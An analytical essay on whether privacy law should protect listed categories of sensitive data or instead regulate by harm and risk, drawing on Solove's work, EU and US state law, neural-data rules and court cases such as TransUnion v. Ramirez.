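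Simon Lermen and colleagues, in *Large-scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), tested how well language models could match pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person. In the best case, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they claimed were correct. The Facebook figures don't include this second measure, which shows how far to trust a positive result. But the experiment only tested identification, and a model that can identify people won't necessarily be as good at guessing their health or religion.

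### When the inference is wrong

Correct inferences may expose something private. Solove responds to doubts about accuracy by arguing that wrong inferences also cause harm, because they may lead to bad decisions about people. In the example above, 1,900 people could lose a job or pay more for insurance because of a condition they don't have.

Solove thinks a false claim can still be sensitive data, and this is also the position in EU law. *Russmedia* (2025) is another example besides the *Meta* ruling. An anonymous advertiser falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, and the court treated the advertisement as sensitive data about her.

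Solove's reply is a good reason to regulate unreliable inferences, but a weaker reason to treat all the underlying records as sensitive. If a model is wrong about most of the shoppers it flags, their purchase records have not revealed much about their health. The harm comes from a company guessing and acting on the guess, and a law can restrict that without applying Article 9 to every grocery receipt.

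### Does the collapse follow?

The categories collapse if data counts as sensitive whenever someone *could* infer a sensitive fact from it. Lawmakers could choose a test that doesn't depend on whether such an inference is possible.

Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), would first ask whether an organisation intends to reveal or use sensitive information. If it claims no such intention, they would also look at the context. Under this test, the supermarket would not be processing health data if it studied its sales to stock its shelves, but it would be if it set out to find customers with diabetes.

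Colorado's privacy rules similarly have a separate category for "sensitive data inferences", which are inferences that a business uses to indicate a sensitive trait. IAPP's *Privacy by Proxy* gives the example of deducing a person's religion from location data that shows a visit to a mosque. Location records therefore become sensitive when a business uses them to work out who is Muslim, but they are not automatically religious data. A business that draws such an inference without consent must delete it within 24 hours and meet several other conditions.

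A purpose test works poorly for companies that leave the inference to someone else. A data broker can sell location records without caring what they show, and the buyer can search them for visits to abortion clinics. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission sued the broker Kochava over such sales. Quinn and Malgieri's backstop might catch such a seller, but only if regulators are willing to consider what its buyers are likely to do.

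Language models pose a similar problem because a general-purpose model has no particular purpose until someone asks it a question. Ogbogu would use enforceable impact assessments to regulate the model's ability to make inferences. This is also a capability test, but it applies to the model, so it doesn't turn every Reddit comment into sensitive data.

Other tests depend on how likely or reliable the inference is. Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss reliability as a possible condition for treating data as sensitive, alongside the company's intention. The UK's data protection regulator has advised organisations to consider how certain an inference is and whether they are drawing it deliberately. A certainty threshold would exclude far-fetched inferences, which are the main reason the capability test is so broad.

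But reliability should not be the only condition for protection. If it were, a company could escape the stricter rules by showing that its model was unreliable, and the 1,900 people the model had wrongly flagged would lose protection because of its mistakes. It makes more sense to require a company to prove that an inference is reliable before drawing it, as Wachter and Mittelstadt propose in their right to reasonable inferences.

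Solove's argument therefore works better against EU law than against Colorado's. The EU court has said that neither intention nor correctness is required, and it has accepted probability without setting a threshold for it. Even so, the GDPR does not fully follow the capability test. For example, a photograph often reveals a person's race, but the regulation's preamble says that processing photographs should not systematically count as processing special categories of data.

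Solove could reply that adopting a purpose test means accepting his main point, since the test depends on what a company does with data rather than what the data is. That seems right, but lawmakers would not have to give up their lists of sensitive categories. They can require consent before a company infers someone's religion without having to decide whether a restaurant bill is religious data.

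### Arbitrary lists, blurred borders and proxies

Solove also objects to the lists for reasons that would apply even if the law ignored inference. He thinks they are arbitrary and that no coherent theory explains what belongs on them. The GDPR lists trade union membership but not bank records or a person's location. California protects precise location and the contents of private messages. A woman hiding from a violent former husband has far more to fear if someone reveals her address than if they reveal her union membership.

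"Arbitrary" is a little strong for the European list. Governments and employers have persecuted people for most of the traits on it, which explains why lawmakers chose them. But this history doesn't justify using the same list to decide how strictly to protect data against other dangers, such as stalking or fraud.

The borders of the categories are also blurred. A cancer diagnosis is clearly health data, but it's less clear whether a gym membership or a daily step count is. Veganism could be a diet or a philosophical belief. Every legal category has hard cases, and courts usually decide them, so blurred borders alone would not make the lists useless. Inference makes the problem worse because it can turn an easy case, such as a grocery receipt, into a hard one.

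The proxy objection is the hardest to answer by redefining sensitive data. Suppose a lender refuses applicants from certain postal codes, and most of those it refuses are black. The lender has never recorded or inferred anyone's race and may not have intended to discriminate, so a purpose test could miss the problem. The postal code also doesn't need to reliably predict any one applicant's race, as long as the correlation is strong enough to affect the group.

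Strict protection of sensitive data can make this kind of discrimination harder to find. To check whether postal codes are standing in for race, the lender needs to know or estimate its applicants' race, which is data that Article 9 restricts. Loyens & Loeff note that the Digital Omnibus would add a provision to the EU's AI Act allowing organisations to process sensitive data to detect and reduce bias. Discrimination law in both the EU and the United States can already cover some uses of proxies, because it can apply to a practice based on its effect on a group, whatever data the company used.

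## Would regulating by harm and risk work better?

Solove wants much of privacy law to work like discrimination law, by looking at how a company treats people. Under his harm and risk approach, legal protection would be proportionate to the harm that handling data causes or may cause, regardless of the type of data. Lawmakers would write specific rules against harms they already understand and add a general provision against handling data in ways that create unreasonable risk.

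Solove uses "harm" to mean bad consequences for individuals or society, and "risk" to mean the likelihood and gravity of harm that has not happened yet. In *Privacy Harms* (2022), law professor Danielle Citron and Solove sort harms into seven kinds: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms are the broadest kind, since they include manipulating people, withholding information they need for a decision, and defeating their expectations about their data. A shopper whom Target scored for pregnancy could claim an autonomy harm even if she never received a coupon.

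This breadth lets the approach protect people from more than financial loss. But if defeating someone's expectations is a harm, then nearly every unexpected inference is harmful, much as nearly all data can be sensitive. Harm would then be too broad a category to guide regulation, unless regulators can tell small harms from large ones and respond proportionately.

Solove's 2023 draft proposed regulating "use, harm, and risk", and its abstract stated that data is not harmful unless someone uses it in a harmful or risky way. In the published version, Solove dropped "use" from the title, removed that statement, and made protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, transferring, and using data. The core of the proposal is the same, but the change matters because a law that regulated only use would let a company collect any data it wanted and promise to use it responsibly later.

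In The Hill article *A smarter way to prevent the misuse of personal data*, the data scientist Ellie Graeden argues for regulating outcomes. She points out that a negligent driver who runs someone over is liable whether he was in a car or on a jet ski. But traffic law also has speed limits, which apply before anyone is hurt. Solove's approach covers risk as well as harm for much the same reason.

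### A bishop's bank account

Solove uses data about religion to show why the kind of data is a poor guide to how to regulate it. Suppose a bank refuses to open an account for a well-known bishop because of his faith. Keeping religion confidential would not help him, since everyone already knows his religion. A rule against refusing customers because of their religion would protect him whether the bank read about him in a newspaper, inferred his faith from payments to a religious bookshop, or used an unrelated fact, such as an old parking fine, as a pretext.

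This rule still needs a list, because lawmakers have to decide which traits a bank may not use as reasons to refuse a customer. But that list is more stable than a list of sensitive data, which would have to grow as better algorithms make it possible to infer someone's religion from data such as a grocery receipt.

The bishop is a convenient example, though, because his religion is already public. A woman who has secretly left her family's religion may fear exposure far more than discrimination, and a ban on discrimination would not help her if a company revealed her secret. Discrimination is also hard to prove, whereas an employer who never learns an applicant's religion can't hold it against her. For this reason, the genetic information act both bans discrimination and limits what employers can learn. Solove's approach allows confidentiality rules where exposure is the harm, so the bishop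 example works best as an argument against using one remedy for every danger.

It also raises the question of what privacy law adds, since discrimination law already covers most of the bishop's case. Angel and Calo (2024) criticise the tradition that grew out of Solove's earlier taxonomy of privacy problems. They argue that privacy scholars now study almost any harm involving information, including discrimination and manipulation, without explaining what makes it a privacy harm. A legislature could accept this criticism and still adopt Solove's rules, perhaps under another name. But it would need to decide which regulator enforces them, and a privacy agency may know little about lending.

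Rules based on categories can also hinder beneficial uses, such as Solove's example of checking loans for racial bias. Federal rules generally stop car lenders from asking borrowers their race, so the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated it from surnames and addresses. In 2013 the bureau and the Justice Department used such estimates in a case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers. Lenders complained that the method misclassified many people. Still, the bureau was inferring race without borrowers' consent in order to protect them, and a strict consent rule would have made that very difficult.

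### Neural data as a test

Several US states have recently chosen the approach Solove opposes. Colorado was the first to add neural data to the sensitive data in its privacy act, and California followed (Browning, 2025, *On the Same Wavelength*). Connecticut's definition of neural data covers only the central nervous system, while California's also covers the peripheral nerves but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information".

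California's exclusion keeps the categories from collapsing, because a heart rate record doesn't become neural data when a company uses it to estimate someone's stress. But it leaves open the gap that led Solove to call such protection insufficient in his October 2026 essay. An employer who can't lawfully record workers' brain signals might still use eye movements and a fitness band to learn whether they are tired or distracted.

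Others have reached similar conclusions. The review article *Beyond neural data* argues for protecting "cognitive biometrics", a wider class that includes data from fitness wearables and virtual-reality headsets when companies use it to infer mental states. The World Economic Forum (2025) wants regulators to protect people against harmful inferences about their mental states "regardless of the data source". *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies, unions and lawmakers in California are arguing over what employers may do with brain data. A rule against dismissing a worker because of an estimate of her mood would apply whether the estimate came from a brain sensor or a webcam.

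In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), José Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also favours rules based on how data is used. He begins with a 2023 ruling by Chile's Supreme Court, in a case where he contributed to the winning side's brief. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought an Emotiv headset that records electrical activity in the brain. Under his free licence, he could not access his own recordings, but Emotiv could keep them and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. The court held that the company had violated his constitutional rights.

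Girardi did not have to prove that anyone had used the recordings against him. His case suggests a reason to protect neural data as a category after all. Nobody knows what future algorithms will be able to infer from a brain recording made today, so it is hard to write rules for each harmful use in advance. Restricting who may collect and keep such recordings is a crude precaution, but it doesn't require predicting what the recordings will reveal.

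### Are categories at least simpler?

The law professor Paul Ohm defended lists of sensitive data in a 2015 article, *Sensitive Information*. He would list a kind of data because it can lead to harm, not because it is dangerous in itself. He would also consider how probable the harm is, whether people usually share the data in confidence, and whether most people have the same concern. The list therefore serves as a proxy for harm. Ohm prefers it to a law that judges each use in context because a list is simpler to apply and a legislature is more likely to pass it.

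Solove replies that lists only look simple, because inference and the blurred borders between categories make it hard to say which data a list covers. That is a problem for lists, but it doesn't show that a harm standard would be easier to apply. A supermarket's lawyer who can't say whether purchase records are health data may also be unable to say whether studying them creates an unreasonable risk. Solove's specific rules would often be simple. A ban on using health predictions in hiring, for example, is about as easy to follow as any list. Ohm's objection is therefore strongest against the general provision.

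The United States already has a provision of this kind, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair business practices. Federal law defines these as practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The provision covers neural data, although the law doesn't mention it. But Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that applying these tests case by case limits the FTC's power.

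The FTC's case against the location broker Kochava shows how slow harm-based enforcement can be. In 2023, a federal judge dismissed the first complaint because the FTC had not explained why selling the data made substantial injury likely, but he allowed the agency to amend it. He let a more detailed complaint proceed in February 2024, about a year and a half after the FTC first sued. A ban on selling records of visits to clinics would have been quicker to enforce, but it would not have covered new kinds of revealing data.

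### Who judges the risk, and when?

Solove concedes several difficulties. The first, raised by the law professor Margot Kaminski, is that risk regulation is often "not well suited to unquantifiable and contested individualized harms". Suppose a retailer's pregnancy score saves a million customers two dollars each but reveals the pregnancies of twenty women to violent partners. There is no agreed way to weigh the savings against the harm, and an assessor who looks at the average customer will hardly notice the twenty women. Solove accepts the point and answers that the law must reduce overall risk and also give harmed individuals a way to obtain redress.

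Most laws also leave companies to assess the risks they create, which Solove compares to asking a fox to assess the danger to the chickens. Making companies disclose their assessments would discourage them from doing them carelessly and then ignoring them. But a company that expects the public to read its assessment may write it as public relations. A regulator with enough staff could probably get most of the benefit of disclosure by inspecting confidential assessments at random.

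Regulators would also have to decide when to review an AI system. Requiring approval before release comes close to licensing and may delay useful products, but if regulators wait until afterwards, people may already have been harmed.

General-purpose AI makes regulating by harm and risk harder, because people use one model for many purposes. Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo, whom Solove quotes, think it "nearly impossible to assess the risks associated with it in any meaningful way". The law could divide the job of assessing risk between developers and the companies that use their models. A company that screens job applicants with a chatbot can assess that use even if the developer could not have foreseen it. This does not help with private users, such as a man who asks a model to work out where a stranger on Reddit lives. For those uses, only the developer can test the model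 and restrict its answers.

Solove rejects the individual control model partly because people can't foresee what algorithms will infer about them, and writes in the 2026 essay that "we're flying blind". But a company that has to predict the harm from its data would seem to need the same foresight, and Solove does not fully resolve this problem.

The difficulty of predicting inferences mostly doesn't prevent the law from regulating harmful uses, because a company can assess a use when it plans it. Target needed to consider the consequences of a pregnancy score when it decided to build one, and by then it had the data, the statisticians and a plan. It did not need to predict in 2002 everything that its purchase records might one day reveal. The law can also require a company to reassess the risks whenever it uses the data for something new, which would be unreasonable to ask of every shopper.

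Collection and transfer, which Solove added in the published version of his proposal, are different. A broker that sells purchase records can't know what the buyer's algorithms will find in them, and a company that stores data for ten years can't know what its own algorithms will find. Regulators would probably have to fall back on general precautions for these activities, such as limits on how long companies keep data and who they sell it to. Those precautions look much like existing data protection law.

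### Laws that already use risk

Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Solove calls this trigger circular, because an organisation has to assess the risk to learn whether it must assess the risk. It is only partly circular, because the regulation gives examples that always qualify and national authorities publish lists of others. A company can therefore often make a quick check before a full assessment. But one of the regulation's examples is large-scale processing of special categories of data, so the trigger still depends partly on the list of categories Solove wants to abandon. The Digital Omnibus, still under negotiation, would replace the national lists with common European ones.

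These assessments can matter when a court reviews them. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force's impact assessment, made under closely related UK rules, was defective. The police had written it on the mistaken assumption that the system did not infringe the right to privacy. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned, had to sue to get this ruling, and few assessments receive such scrutiny.

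The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some, places heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as systems for hiring or credit scoring, and requires little more than disclosure from others. Solove considers this a step in the right direction. The high-risk list still relies on categories, but they are mostly uses of AI rather than kinds of data. The bans, in force since February 2025, cover some inferences. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. But the ban doesn't cover inferring the same emotions from the wording of their emails, so the source of the data still matters.

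The AI Act's high-risk duties have no track record yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay most of them until December 2027 and some until August 2028. On TeachPrivacy, Solove calls it "magical thinking" to hope that loosening the AI Act and the GDPR will produce a European AI industry.

California's risk assessment rules, which took effect in January 2026, require a business to weigh the risks against the benefits before it sells personal data, processes sensitive data, or uses automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. The rules also cover some inferences directly, including those an employer draws about workers' performance or health by systematically observing them. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess what they were already doing, so there is little evidence about results. Solove's article mentions California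 as a notable exception to the secrecy of assessments, because its statute provides for sending them to regulators. Under the final rules, however, a business sends in only a summary, and the state sees the full assessment only if it asks.

A New York City law suggests what may go wrong. Since 2023, employers who use certain hiring algorithms have had to publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such algorithms, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the researchers could not tell who was breaking it. A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would give companies at least as much room to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

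### When American courts ask for harm

A law about harm is also difficult to enforce in US federal courts, which hear a private lawsuit only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. This requirement has long caused problems in data breach cases, because thieves may wait years before using what they stole. In *Risk and Anxiety*, Solove and Citron write that the question of harm has "confounded courts" in these cases. They argue that a heightened risk of fraud and the resulting anxiety are themselves injuries.

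The Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and flagged as possible matches anyone whose first and last names were the same as those on the list. Sergio Ramirez discovered this when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. The court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to lenders or other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts, and that the other 6,332 could not. It compared the files of those 6,332 to an insulting letter written and then left in a desk drawer. The court held that the risk of TransUnion sending the reports out later was not enough for damages.

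The alerts were crude inferences. Under the court's reasoning, if a retailer secretly and wrongly labeled a shopper as ill, the shopper probably could not sue for damages in federal court until the retailer shared the label or acted on it. Claims based on many of the autonomy harms in Citron and Solove's typology would face the same obstacle.

Solove wants privacy law to focus on harm, but he objects when judges require plaintiffs to prove it. These views are consistent because, as Citron and Solove argue, whether a plaintiff should have to prove harm depends on the purpose of the lawsuit. She should have to show what she lost if the suit is meant to compensate her, but harm to her in particular is often irrelevant if the suit is meant to deter companies from breaking the law. Legislators can therefore use harm to decide what to prohibit without requiring every plaintiff to prove it. Congress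 can't simply adopt this approach, however, because the Supreme Court derives the injury requirement from the Constitution.

State courts can set their own rules, but state privacy statutes seldom let individuals sue. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, Solove (2026) reports that nearly half the states have broad consumer privacy laws. Almost all of these laws leave enforcement to public officials, and even California's lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches. The individual redress that Solove offers in answer to Kaminski would therefore require new state rights to sue, or regulators willing to seek compensation for the people harmed.

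European courts are more open to such claims. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and one man was upset to learn that it had linked him with a party he disliked. The postal service had not shared the label with anyone else, as was true of most of the TransUnion files. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation, but that national courts may not reject a claim because the distress was too slight.
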